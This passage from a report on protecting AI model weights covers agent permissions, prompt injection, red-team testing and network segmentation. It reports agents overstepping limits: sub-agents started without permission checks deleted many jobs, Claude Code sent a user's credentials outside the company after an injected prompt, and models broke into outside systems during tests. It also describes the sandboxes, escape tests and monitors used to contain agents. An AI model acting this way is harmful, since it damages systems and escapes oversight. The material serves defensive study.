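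In the worked example, the 60 programs that borrowed the node credential would have got only encrypted files. The method can also protect weights from a cloud provider's administrators, which is valuable to a developer that rents most of its machines.

But a correct fingerprint shows only which software is running, and that software may have flaws. If an attacker exploits the approved inference program, the attacker's code may run inside the protected area along with the weights. Researchers have also extracted secrets from protected areas by measuring memory use, timing or other side effects, and current chips remain weak against physical attacks. Staff who can add software to the approved list have effective access to the weights, so changes to that list need two-person approval as well. Engineers also find it harder to investigate faults on a machine whose memory they can't inspect.

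### Whose rights should an AI agent have?

An AI agent is a program with an account, but its owner can't list in advance everything it will do. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions may not be predictable at deployment. They also ask how to treat an agent that combines data from several sources, since the combined data may be more sensitive than any one source. NIST has not yet published its answers, and the NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the work as soliciting comments.

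The simplest arrangement is to let an agent use its user's account, as developers often do with coding agents on their own laptops. The agent then has all the user's access rights, including many that the task doesn't need, and nobody can tell from the logs whether the user or the agent took an action. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends giving every agent a separate identity with its own keys.

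A separate identity can create a different problem if its rights are too broad. In one of the guide's examples, an organisation gives an agent wide access to install software updates on every device. A user outside the IT team asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own account has permission to, even though the user's does not. Security specialists call such a program a confused deputy.

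A sensible rule would be to allow an action only if the user's rights and the agent's current task both permit it. An engineer may be allowed to delete any job on a cluster, but an agent asked to tidy up one experiment should be able to delete only that experiment's jobs. The system has to check this at each action, since a check made only when the agent starts will miss later changes. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a version of this for the desktop agent Cowork, which gets a token with reduced rights for each session. Anthropic can revoke the token without affecting the user's own login. The company has not settled whether agents should generally have their own identity or inherit the user's rights, and suggests the answer may be a mixture.

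Agents can also start other agents, so these limits have to apply to every agent in the chain. On one of Anthropic's most sensitive clusters, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task, and outdated instructions led it to start sub-agents with their permission checks turned off. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how staff discovered the problem. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but had no monitoring record to confirm this. The mistake would have done much less damage if the sub-agent's account had been able to delete only jobs that it or its parent had started. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends preventing agents from changing their own privileges, and giving any approved delegation an expiry time and a record of who granted it.

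### How hidden instructions turn rights into a route

Language models can't reliably separate instructions from the material they read. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in a web page, document or email, a method known as prompt injection. If an agent follows the hidden instructions, the attacker can use whatever rights the agent has.

An agent with permission to use two systems can create a path between them, even if the network doesn't connect them directly. Suppose an agent reads outside bug reports, searches a private code repository and posts messages to a staff channel. A bug report with hidden instructions could make the agent copy private code into a message, or send a convincing request to an engineer who has access to the weights.

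Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, divide such attacks into seven stages, including persistence in an agent's memory and lateral movement to other users or applications. They reviewed 36 studies and real incidents involving deployed language-model systems. At least 21 attacks passed through four or more stages according to the abstract, or at least 15 according to the introduction. Even if the lower count is right, defenders probably have to prepare for more than a single bad answer. But many of the cases are research demonstrations, so they are weak evidence of how often criminals succeed.

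Training models to resist hidden instructions helps, but not enough to rely on. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark of such attacks, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, rising to about 5% to 6% of cases after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses. Users can also pass on harmful instructions unknowingly. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. The prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials outside the company, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that the only reliable defense in this case would have been controls around the agent that kept the credentials out of its reach or blocked the outgoing connection.

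An organisation can give an agent only the tools it needs for each task. An agent that answers questions about a database can have read-only access, and one that summarises web pages needs no access to private files. The most dangerous combination of abilities is reading untrusted material, accessing sensitive data and sending information out, because together they can let an attacker steal the data. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft, although an agent that can change systems could still cause damage.

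For tasks that need all three abilities, the Australian Signals Directorate suggests dividing the work between agents with different roles. One agent can read outside material but not act on it. It passes a short structured result to a second agent, which can act but never reads the original. The second agent still has to treat the result as untrusted. Anthropic warns that designers may trust a sub-agent's output more than a web page, even if the sub-agent has just read that page.

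### What the defences for agents cost

Asking a person to approve each action is a limited safeguard because people quickly stop paying attention. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent could work without asking, and requests fell by 84%. Unlike most security controls, the sandbox also made the product more convenient.

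Anthropic also offers a mode in which another model checks proposed actions. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions that overstep the agent's task. This may be useful inside a sandbox, but the miss rate is too high for it to be the only protection for model weights.

Strong isolation has other drawbacks. Anthropic first ran all of Cowork in a virtual machine, and a startup failure in that machine made the product unusable. The company later moved the part that communicates with the user out of the virtual machine and left the agent's code inside. Customers' security teams also found that their software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic provides logs that administrators can retrieve afterwards, but acknowledges that these are not the same as live monitoring.

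The Australian Signals Directorate says organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. Anthropic, by contrast, says its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected a year earlier. An AI developer that uses agents throughout its research is unlikely to accept the Directorate's limit, but could still apply it to model weights, because an agent can start training jobs and test models through an interface without being able to read the weight files.

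### Anthropic's hardening programme

Anthropic began a company-wide security programme in early April 2026, partly because its existing methods for controlling access and monitoring had not been designed for its growing number of autonomous agents. The company also considered Mythos capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and was adding new infrastructure quickly.

Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. Other work included retiring old configurations and shared services, isolating workloads more tightly and recording more of what happens on each machine.

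The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. If the 150 engineers each spent two to three months on the programme, it took about 25 to 38 years of engineering work, not counting the researchers' time or the product delays.

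What this achieved is hard to judge because Anthropic has not published how many accounts lost standing access or how many still have it. Later that summer it disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during tests, but those tests ran on a partner's network, so the incidents provide little evidence about the new controls. They do show a gap in the programme's scope, and Anthropic acknowledges that it had missed evaluations, especially those run by other companies. The programme is better evidence of how disruptive such work can be, since even a company with a large security team had to interrupt other work to remove access that had built up over several years of growth.

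### Insider risk and the speed of research

An insider already has valid access rights, so better authentication does little to stop one. The insider may be dishonest, under pressure from a foreign government or deceived. Anthropic's February 2026 report says its protections for weights are not meant to withstand "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Requiring a second person's approval makes theft harder for these insiders, but Anthropic doesn't claim that it is enough.

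Giving fewer people access helps protect against both insiders and stolen logins, but the time it takes up depends on how often it interrupts people's work. Suppose 300 researchers each needed approval three times a week and waited 20 minutes each time. They would lose 300 hours a week, the working time of seven or eight full-time staff. If the researchers instead used an interface that didn't require approval each time, and only ten people needed approval to read the weights, once a week each, the loss would be just over three hours. The company would also have to build and maintain the interface, but at this scale that would probably be worthwhile.

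Secret research methods are harder to protect this way, because an employee can reveal a valuable idea in a short conversation, which file permissions cannot prevent. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), identifies 44 ways in which such knowledge could leak. Its main recommendation is to divide projects into compartments, so that each person knows only what their work requires. At the security levels meant to withstand the most capable states, it considers isolated facilities, intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

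Compartments are likely to slow research much more than limits on weight files do. Researchers who can't read the weights can still discuss experiments with colleagues, but those in a compartment may never learn that another team has solved the same problem, and colleagues outside it can't point out their mistakes. A developer could therefore restrict access to weights tightly for everyone and use compartments only for the few methods whose loss would do serious harm.

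## How do red teams test whether the barriers hold?

To find out whether a firewall rule or an access list blocks what it is meant to block, someone has to try to get past it. Organisations do this in several ways, which differ in cost and in how closely they resemble a real attack.

### Scans, penetration tests, red teams and joint exercises

In a vulnerability scan, software checks each machine for known flaws and missing updates. A company can run one every night, but the scanner doesn't combine the flaws it finds into an attack route. In a penetration test, people or programs exploit the flaws they find to learn how much access each one gives. The European Central Bank's guidance on testing banks, the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), points out that penetration tests often cover only a single system. They therefore don't assess a targeted attack on a whole organisation.

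A red team picks a target, such as the stored model weights, and tries to reach it by any route its rules permit, including deceiving staff. The defenders usually don't know about the test, because it is partly meant to check whether they notice. In a joint exercise, also called purple teaming, attackers and defenders go through an attack together, so the defenders can adjust an alarm and retest it the same afternoon.

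| Test | What the organisation learns | Do the defenders know? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Which machines have known flaws | Yes | Misses new flaws and combinations of flaws |
| Penetration test | What an attacker could do with the flaws in one system | Usually | Rarely covers staff or their response |
| Red team | Whether an attacker could reach a target unnoticed | No, apart from a few managers | Slow and costly, and follows only a few routes |
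| Joint exercise | Which steps of an attack set off alarms | Yes | Little evidence of how defenders cope with a surprise |

Scanning first makes sense, because a red team might otherwise spend a month reaching a server through a missing update that a scan would have found overnight.

### An exercise at an AI developer

A company that wants to know whether an intruder could steal the weights of one of its unreleased models can take much of its method from TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red Teaming). The ECB wrote the framework mainly for banks, but any sector may use it.

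The company first appoints a control team, a handful of people who know about the test and manage it. At least one of them needs to be senior in the escalation chain for security alerts, so that if the defenders notice the red team, that person can stop them from calling the police or shutting down a training run.

An outside firm then studies which attackers are likely and what they could find out about the company, such as leaked passwords or staff posts about internal software. The ECB requires at least three attack scenarios, which together must threaten the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the organisation's systems. For an AI developer, these could be a state intelligence service copying weights, a saboteur altering a checkpoint and an extortionist shutting down the inference servers. Suppose the company tests the weight theft first.

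The red team lists the chosen attacker's methods using two MITRE catalogues, ATT&CK for intrusions in general and ATLAS for attacks on AI systems. The team then follows that list instead of using its own favourite methods, because defenders learn to spot the testers they know. At one US federal agency, CISA found that the defenders were used to in-house red teams with particular methods, and that an unfamiliar team got past nearly all their alarms.

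The next step is to set rules for the test. The ECB's contracts forbid testers to destroy equipment, make uncontrolled changes to data, enter systems outside the agreed scope, or threaten, blackmail or bribe employees. An AI developer would probably also forbid them to copy real weights, change a live training job or read customers' prompts. The rules should also require the control team to halt the test if a training run slows down, or if the red team reaches another company's system or finds signs of a real intruder.

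The exercise begins from an assumed breach, with the red team already in control of a container on a data-processing worker, much like the intruder at Hugging Face. This suits a company that mainly wants to test its internal boundaries, because the result depends less on whether someone opens a deceptive email. CISA (2023) describes a team that got in after sending such emails to seven people, whereas the team in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) sent them to 13 and failed to get in that way.

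The red team's target is a decoy weight file that has the name, size and format of a real checkpoint but contains random numbers. It sits in the real weight store under the same access rules and alarms, so if the team can read it, an intruder could read the real weights. Using a decoy also means that no tester ends up with a copy of the model. The team can also try to send the file out of the network. Random numbers don't compress, so the company should provide a second decoy a quarter of the size to imitate a thief who compresses the weights fourfold.

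For each step, the red team records the time, the account it used and the control that should have stopped it. The log of this invented exercise might look as follows.

| Hours from start | Boundary crossed | Control that was missing | Defenders' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Container to the node's cloud credentials | Block on the node's credential service | None |
| 26 | Data zone to a shared package server | Default deny towards shared services | An alert, which nobody read until hour 50 |
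| 75 | Package server to a training node | Signature check on packages | Investigation of the package server only |
| 122 | Training node to the decoy file | Limit on which jobs may read which models | An alert, read at once |
| 140 | None | None | Defenders cut off the training node |

After the test, the red team and the defenders both write reports. Under guidance in the ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) series, the red team should list the targets it reached and failed to reach, the routes that worked and those that didn't, any help it received, and the root cause of each success. The defenders match their records to the red team's log, and the two groups then replay the attack step by step.

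Looking for root causes prevents narrow repairs. The company could fix the problem at hour 26 by closing one connection to the package server. But if that connection was a temporary exception that nobody removed, there are probably others like it, and the better repair is to give them all expiry dates. After the repairs, the red team should repeat the same attack and then spend a few days looking for a way around the changes.

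### Measuring speed and counting routes

In this exercise, the red team reached the decoy after 122 hours (the time to objective), and a person recognised the intrusion after 50 hours (the time to detection). The defenders had 72 hours to respond but did not shut the red team out until hour 140, 18 hours too late. A company that reported only its time to detection would look safer than it is. It could close the 18-hour gap by responding faster or by adding a barrier that delays the intruder.

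These times come from one team on one occasion, so they're only rough guides to how long a real attacker would take. They also depend on the starting point, so a company that wants to know whether it is improving should compare tests that begin from the same foothold, with the same amount of help from the control team.

The number of independent paths is harder to count but more useful for planning repairs. Suppose the red team finds four routes from the worker to the weight store:

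- package server, then training node
- package server, then job scheduler
- monitoring server, then training node
- monitoring server, then backup system

At most two of these routes have no intermediate machine in common, so the company has two independent paths. By Menger's theorem in graph theory, this number equals the smallest number of machines a defender must secure to cut every route. Securing the package server and the monitoring server would close all four routes.

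Shared accounts also affect the number of independent paths. If every route depends on the same administrator's password, there is only one independent path, and protecting that account blocks them all. The team can count only the routes it found, so the true number may be higher.

### What CISA's red teams found

CISA tests US federal agencies and, on request, the operators of critical infrastructure. The reports on the three tests below are among the most detailed public accounts of red teams crossing internal boundaries, though none of the tests involved an AI developer.

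The 2022 test ran for three months at a large organisation that had divided its network logically and by site. The red team got into workstations at two sites by email, then took over a domain controller, the server that checks logins on a Windows network. Firewall rules let the servers that distribute software communicate with their counterparts at every other site, and the team moved between sites through these servers. At one site, only domain controllers could communicate across the separate public and private networks, so the team used them to get across. CISA considered the organisation's security mature, yet its defenders never detected the team, even when it tried to set off alarms.

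In 2023, CISA ran a longer test, called SILENTSHIELD, at a federal agency without warning its defenders. The team entered one zone through an unpatched web server and took over the whole zone, but couldn't get into the agency's Windows network because it had no credentials that worked there. It later got into the Windows network by email and found a file of administrator passwords that a former employee had left on an open file share. Two of those passwords, both more than eight years old, helped the team take over the whole Windows domain. Trust links between organisations then let it reach a machine at another agency.

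SILENTSHIELD ran for about eight months. The security team did not detect it in the first five, partly because the agency's groups did not talk to one another. System administrators spent weeks investigating odd traffic without the security team's knowledge. In the remaining three months, CISA met the defenders every week but withheld the names of the machines and files it had used, so the defenders had to learn to find them. During this phase, the owners of the first zone discovered that several of their firewalls had been off or misconfigured. The agency later removed over 30% of its service accounts and rebuilt whole clusters of servers.

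In a test that CISA published in November 2024, the red team got in through a back door on a web server, apparently left there by an earlier security test. From there the team reached a shared file store that let an administrator of one connected machine read every user's files. The team collected 61 private login keys, some of which gave root access to hundreds of servers, and had control of a domain controller about two weeks after getting in.

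These defenders did better. After CISA formally reported the web server's flaw, they hunted for intruders and over several weeks cut the red team's access to four machines, then had to stand down so that the test could continue. They noticed much less on the Windows side, where the red team moved almost freely.

| Test | How the team moved between zones | What held | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
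| Infrastructure operator, 2022 | Software-distribution servers with access to every site | A multi-factor prompt at one target | None |
| Federal agency, 2023 | Old administrator passwords and shared login servers | One zone boundary, while the team lacked credentials | None by the security team in five months |
| Infrastructure operator, published 2024 | Login keys in a shared file store; management servers | The network of industrial equipment | Much of the Linux activity, little of the Windows activity |

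The last test also included 13 deliberately noisy actions. In one, the team tried to send out 1 GB of mock sensitive data. A proxy probably blocked the first attempt, but the team then sent the data in 100 MB pieces, and the defenders responded hours later. A limit on the size of each transfer therefore does little to protect an AI model unless the total is also limited. Monitoring can miss large transfers, though the 10,000 such pieces needed to send a 1 TB model should be noticeable. At the federal agency, a bug in one of the team's tools sent 8 GB over the network in an afternoon, and the monitoring tools didn't flag it as unusual.

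These are old tests of a few organisations, published partly because they were instructive, so they can't show how often segmentation fails. But the organisations' main weaknesses match those at Hugging Face in 2026, where the intruder also relied on stored credentials and on a service that could reach several clusters.

More recent results come from CBEST, the UK's programme for testing financial firms. The Bank of England and two other regulators publish a joint report that combines findings from banks, insurers, asset managers and firms that run market infrastructure. The latest edition came out in January 2026 and sets no new requirements, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators publish joint 2025 CBEST thematic report* (2026). American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* highlights weak patching and identity controls, even though these firms are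 among the most closely regulated in the world.

### Mandatory tests of European banks

Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required selected financial firms, including some banks, to undergo red-team tests of their live systems. They must do so at least every three years, though the authorities can change the interval. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) explains how this works for the large banks that the ECB supervises. DORA sets out what a test must achieve, and TIBER-EU, which is not binding, describes how to carry it out.

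The bank runs and pays for the test and remains responsible for the risks. A test manager from the authority checks that the test follows the rules but isn't accountable for the results. A bank of this kind has to get its red team and threat intelligence from outside, although DORA lets some other financial firms use their own testers. An AI developer might do better with a team of its own engineers and outside testers, since its engineers know the systems best but may underestimate attackers they have never studied.

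Preparation may take up to six months. The attack must last at least 12 weeks, because real attackers can take their time. Testers still have less time than a patient attacker and must obey the law, so the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a login or a description of an internal system. The framework requires a log of every leg-up. If the defenders detect the testers and the test can't continue in secret, the rest of it can become a joint exercise as a last resort.

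The bank then has a fixed period to write its reports, replay the attack and plan repairs. The authority issues an attestation that the bank carried out the test properly, which other EU authorities can accept instead of ordering their own tests. It can refuse the attestation if the test broke the rules, but the test has no pass or fail result, so a bank whose defences failed can still receive one.

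That removes a bank's incentive to choose weak testers or a narrow scope, but it works only if the supervisor also follows up on the repairs. The schedule would suit AI developers less well, because a full test can take more than a year from first notice to final attestation, and a research network may change a lot in that time. A developer could reserve full tests for its most important systems and fill the gaps with smaller, more frequent ones.

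### Tests by AI agents

AI agents could make frequent testing affordable. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports the first broad comparison of the two on a live network. Ten professionals and several agents tested a large university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets, five of which were reachable only through a VPN. Every tester had an ordinary student account. In the researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, a supervisor model starts other agents for particular tasks, and a separate module checks findings before submission.

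The researchers scored each finding by its severity and by how hard it was to find and exploit. They counted ten hours of work per tester. The table shows some of the 15 entrants they ranked.

| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
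| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, an earlier research system, with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall and beat nine of the ten professionals. Performance depended heavily on the software around the model. GPT-5 beat five professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS, two when it ran in Codex and none when it ran in CyAgent.

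False positives were the agents' clearest weakness. Two of the professionals' 71 findings were invalid, compared with seven of the 22 submitted by the two versions of ARTEMIS. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the site had sent it back to the login page. Somebody has to check each report, and a developer that runs agents every night could soon have more reports than its engineers can read.

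The professionals and the agents also missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a remote-control tool that requires a graphical screen. ARTEMIS missed it because it handled graphical screens badly. But ARTEMIS broke into an old server that all ten people missed because its page wouldn't open in their browsers. It could follow up to eight leads at once. When Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. It therefore seems to have been worse at noticing flaws than at exploiting them.

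The study provides less evidence about lateral movement. The best professionals tended to use a flaw to go deeper into the network, whereas ARTEMIS usually reported it and moved on. The study provides no evidence about detection, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked.

ARTEMIS with GPT-5 cost about $18 an hour in model fees, and the better version cost $59, compared with about $60 for a professional tester. But the researchers also had someone watching the agents at all times. If that person earned the same rate as a professional tester, the cheaper version would cost about $78 an hour. Automated testing will save money mainly once one person can safely supervise many agents.

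The models in this study date from 2025, and the agents that entered Hugging Face in July 2026 were much more persistent. Agents have also improved on simulated company networks, where researchers can measure lateral movement more directly.

Both developers involved in that summer's incidents now use their own models as attackers. OpenAI is developing tools that let its models regularly test the security of its research environments, looking for flaws in software, shared services and configuration together. Its existing red team is doing the first assessments, and the company wants to move towards continuous testing by autonomous agents. It is also adding automated probes that regularly check whether controls still work, and tripwires, decoys that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. Anthropic has used its models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes since it developed Mythos Preview,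 and now also tells unreleased models to try to break out of its virtual machines.

Neither company has published its results in enough detail to compare them with ARTEMIS. A review at Anthropic found various configuration errors that models had used inside its test environments, but none led to a compromise outside them. Simple probes may provide much of the early benefit. For example, a program that needs no capable model could try one forbidden connection from each zone every hour, which would catch a firewall that someone had switched off by mistake.

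### How to keep a test from harming outsiders

Any test on live systems can do damage. A large scan can overload a service, and an exploit can expose or delete data. Red teams also leave things behind, such as the back door that CISA's team found in 2024. The ECB therefore requires testers to remove their tools and to delete or replace every credential they obtained, and it recommends building in dates after which the tools stop working.

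If a company's red team finds a route into another organisation's network, it should record the route and stop there unless that organisation has agreed to take part. CISA could follow trust links from one federal agency to another because it has legal authority to look for weaknesses across the civilian government, but a company has no such authority over its cloud provider, suppliers or customers.

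An AI agent makes mistakes faster than a person and may misunderstand where the test ends. After its models broke into real organisations during tests on a partner's network, Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. In August 2026 it asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices that it also follows.

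The tester verifies the isolation before each evaluation. The tester also has the model look for weaknesses in the configuration and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People closely supervise this trial, which runs without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends extensive escape testing before an evaluation because the evaluation can involve thousands of runs.

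The tester should also confirm that the task has a solution. If the target is offline or the exercise is broken, an agent often looks for another way to finish and may go out of scope. A red team that uses a decoy file should therefore check that the file exists and that at least one permitted account can read it.

Every prompt has to state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Anthropic wants these written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if someone has misconfigured the firewall. The false claim in the July prompts may have led the models to doubt that the systems they found were real.

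A monitor with a copy of the test's scope follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes outside the scope, the monitor ends the run and alerts a person. Anthropic's own monitor blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic first works with the tester to find out whether they can reliably catch and stop a model that leaves its scope.

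The university study also used human monitors. One researcher watched each agent while a member of the IT department watched the network, and the researchers could end the agent's process, shut down its machine or cut its connection. No agent went out of scope. Having several ways to stop a test is worth the small extra effort, because an agent that has taken over its own machine might interfere with a stop command that runs there.

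### When an attack fails

How much a failed attack shows about the defences depends on why it failed. In CISA's 2022 test, the red team tried twice to log in to the same sensitive system. A request for a second proof of identity stopped one attempt, which is evidence that the control worked, although the test ended before the team could look for a way around it. The other attempt failed for reasons the team never discovered, so it is very weak evidence about the defences.

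An attack can also fail without the defenders noticing it. In the test that CISA published in 2024, an employee opened two malicious files. A security tool stopped both and raised an alert, but nobody read it. A report that recorded only "attack failed" would have left out this failure of detection.

Different testers find different flaws. The ten professionals at the university found 49 flaws, but none of them found more than 13, so a single tester would have missed at least 36. Most of the flaws turned up in only one or two people's results. One tester's failure to find a route to the weight store is therefore fairly weak evidence that no route exists.

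Repeating a failed attack gives stronger evidence that a barrier holds. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) at 95% confidence. That is 95% after one attempt, 26% after ten and 3% after 100. Agents make 100 attempts practical, but attempts by the same model are hardly independent, because they tend to miss the same weaknesses. The figure also applies only to attackers with similar skills, time and rules. For example, a foreign intelligence service might bribe an administrator, which testers are not allowed to do.

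If a barrier stops the red team, the company can give the team access past it so that the barriers further in are tested too. The company can also plant a known weakness somewhere harmless before the test begins. If the team misses that weakness too, its failure to reach the weights is stronger evidence of the team's limits than of the network's security.

Test results also go out of date, since a boundary that held in March may have a new exception by April. Rerunning the relevant attacks whenever a boundary changes would catch many of these exceptions. Automated tests suit this job well because they only have to repeat attacks that a person has already worked out.

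## How well do these measures stop attackers?

A red-team test covers one organisation at one time, so it can't show how much segmentation or access control helps in general. To find that out, researchers need to measure how segmented networks are and compare attacks on networks that differ in little else. They have made some progress with the measurement. The comparisons are mostly small and simulated, and AI agents are now much more capable attackers than those assumed in most of these studies.

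### A single figure for segmentation

Segmentedness, Dube's measure from the 100-host example, has a simple formula. If a network has *n* hosts and its rules permit *E* pairs to communicate, counting each pair once, then

*S* = 1 − *E* / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

The score is the probability that two randomly chosen hosts can't communicate directly, so a flat network scores 0 and a network in which no host may contact another scores 1.

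To estimate the score from random pairs, the owner tries several kinds of connection between each pair and counts the pair as connected if any attempt succeeds. A margin of error ε at 95% confidence requires at least 1.96² / (4ε²) pairs. That is 97 pairs for a margin of 10 percentage points, as given earlier, 385 for 5 points and 9,604 for 1 point.

Dube checked the method on simulated networks of 100,000 hosts and on traffic records from five company networks. The average estimate was almost exactly right each time, which confirms the arithmetic but does not test security. Even in the densest of the five company networks, only about 10% of all pairs of hosts communicated during the few days of recording. Dube suggests that financial firms might aim to block at least 60% of pairs, though no established benchmarks exist. A firm that permitted only the connections it used would block far more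 than 60%, even after adding back rare but necessary ones, such as those for disaster recovery.

Random sampling is a poor way to find a single open route. A network of 100 hosts has 4,950 pairs. If the rules wrongly permit traffic between just one pair, testing 97 pairs at random has about a 2% chance of including it.

If none of the 97 tests finds a connection, Dube's suggested calculation puts the permitted share below 1.5%, with 95% confidence. That limit depends partly on an assumption, made before any testing, that roughly 1% of pairs are connected. Without the assumption, the upper limit rises to 3%, or about 150 pairs in this network, any of which could lead to the model weights.

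The score also counts a connection limited to one narrow service the same as an unrestricted one. It seems most useful for noticing when a network is gradually getting flatter. For the weights themselves, testing every pair that includes a machine storing them is better, and it is practical. In the earlier 100-host example, there are 475 pairs between the five weight-storage machines and the other 95 hosts, so testing them all would take only slightly more work than a random survey with a 5-point margin.

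### What an intruder can reach in several steps

An intruder can pass through several machines, so some measures count what is within *k* steps of the foothold. The simplest counts every host reachable from the foothold through at most *k* permitted connections. *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (Tyagi and Murugesan, 2025) argues that this can overstate the risk, because it treats a connection to a remote-login service the same as one to an application with few privileges.

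The model gives each service a value between 0 and 1 for how easily an intruder could use it to take over the next machine, then multiplies these values along a route. If several routes lead to the same machine, the model calculates the chance that at least one works.

Suppose an intruder on a laptop has a 50% chance of taking over a package server, and a 40% chance of getting from there to the weight store. That route succeeds 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the time. A second route, through a backup system, has chances of 30% and 50% for its two steps, so it succeeds 15% of the time. The chance that at least one route works is 1 − (0.8 × 0.85) = 32%. Closing the route through the package server would cut the intruder's overall chance to 15%.

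Tyagi and Murugesan average these chances over all pairs of different machines to measure lateral movement, LMS*ₖ*. A second measure, BRE*ₖ*, covers the "blast radius" and includes the starting machine. If the average chance is 10% in a network of 100 machines, an intruder can expect to control about 11, including the first.

The method captures shared services, which segmentedness misses, but its inputs are rough judgments about types of service. It also assumes that routes succeed or fail independently. If both routes in the example depend on the same administrator's password, the true chance of reaching the weights could be as low as 20%, and closing one route would help much less than the model predicts. The method is also hard to use on large networks. Dube notes that the computation for each step grows with the cube of the number of machines, so each step takes about a thousand times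 as long on a network with ten times as many machines.

An average over all pairs can also hide a serious problem, because the few pairs that involve the weight store barely affect the average. An AI developer would learn more from the individual figures for reaching the weights from a laptop, a data-processing worker or an evaluation machine.

### Comparisons of flat and segmented networks

Several research groups have compared flat networks with segmented ones, and Dube reviews their designs. Basta, Ikram and colleagues (2022) evaluated microsegmentation with graph measures such as how many machines an attacker can reach and which attack paths remain. Bredesen and Mujeye (2025) simulated an attack on a flat network and on one with firewalls between its zones, and fewer attempts at lateral movement succeeded on the network with firewalls. Osman, Wasicek and colleagues (2020) found fewer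 compromised devices in smart-home networks with stronger segmentation.

All of these results favour segmentation, but they measure different things. A graph model counts the routes a design removes if every rule works as written. It can't show whether the rules do work, or whether an attacker would use a remaining route instead. A staged attack tests the firewalls, but usually with one kind of attack on one small network. The comparison by Bredesen and Mujeye also treats segmentation as either present or absent, so it doesn't help an owner with eight zones decide whether to add a ninth.

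Few of these studies measure how much the defences disrupt people's work, so a network that blocked everything would score very well in most of them. One exception is Wagner, Şahin and colleagues (2016), whose simulation combines how often devices stay usable during an attack with how much the attack slows normal operations. Mujib and Sari (2020) found that microsegmentation in a data-centre network added little delay and caused no traffic loss. That is encouraging, but researchers at an AI developer would probably lose more time waiting for someone to change a rule.

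Segmentation might also help defenders notice an intruder. *Micro-Segmentation Anomaly Detection in Zero-Trust Software-Defined Network Fabrics* (Joseph, 2025) simulated two days of traffic in a company network with five segments. The data contained 250,000 traffic records, 15% of them from attacks. Joseph trained each of two detection models twice, once with labels showing which segment the traffic came from and once without.

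With the labels, the first model caught 92% of attacks, up from 88%, and the second caught 94%, up from 90%. Both models also had a lower false alarm rate overall, although false alarms rose by up to 2% in segments with little traffic. The abstract makes the gain look larger by comparing the better model with labels to the weaker model without them.

These gains may not carry over to a real network, where attacks are much rarer. If the test data had the same 15% share of attacks, the first model wrongly flagged about 0.9% of harmless records. At that rate, if one record in 10,000 belonged to an attack, about 99 of every 100 alarms would be false. Joseph also let all the traffic through while collecting the data, so the study tests detection, not whether the boundaries would have contained an attacker.

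Insurers and incident responders have records of many real intrusions, which is an advantage over any simulation. But firms choose their own controls, and a firm that segments its network probably also installs updates faster and employs more security staff. A lower rate of claims among such firms would therefore not show that segmentation was the cause. Following the same firms before and after they changed one control would give better evidence. Insurance records are also better suited to studying ransomware, which stops a company's work and leads to a claim, than quiet thefts of model weights, which might not lead to a claim for years, if ever.

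Results are also harder to trust when a vendor paid for the test, because the vendor can choose a network and an attack that suit its product and has little reason to publish a failure. Vendors have still produced some of the most relevant recent work, but an independent group should repeat a vendor's result before an AI developer relies on it to protect weights.

### AI agents on simulated company networks

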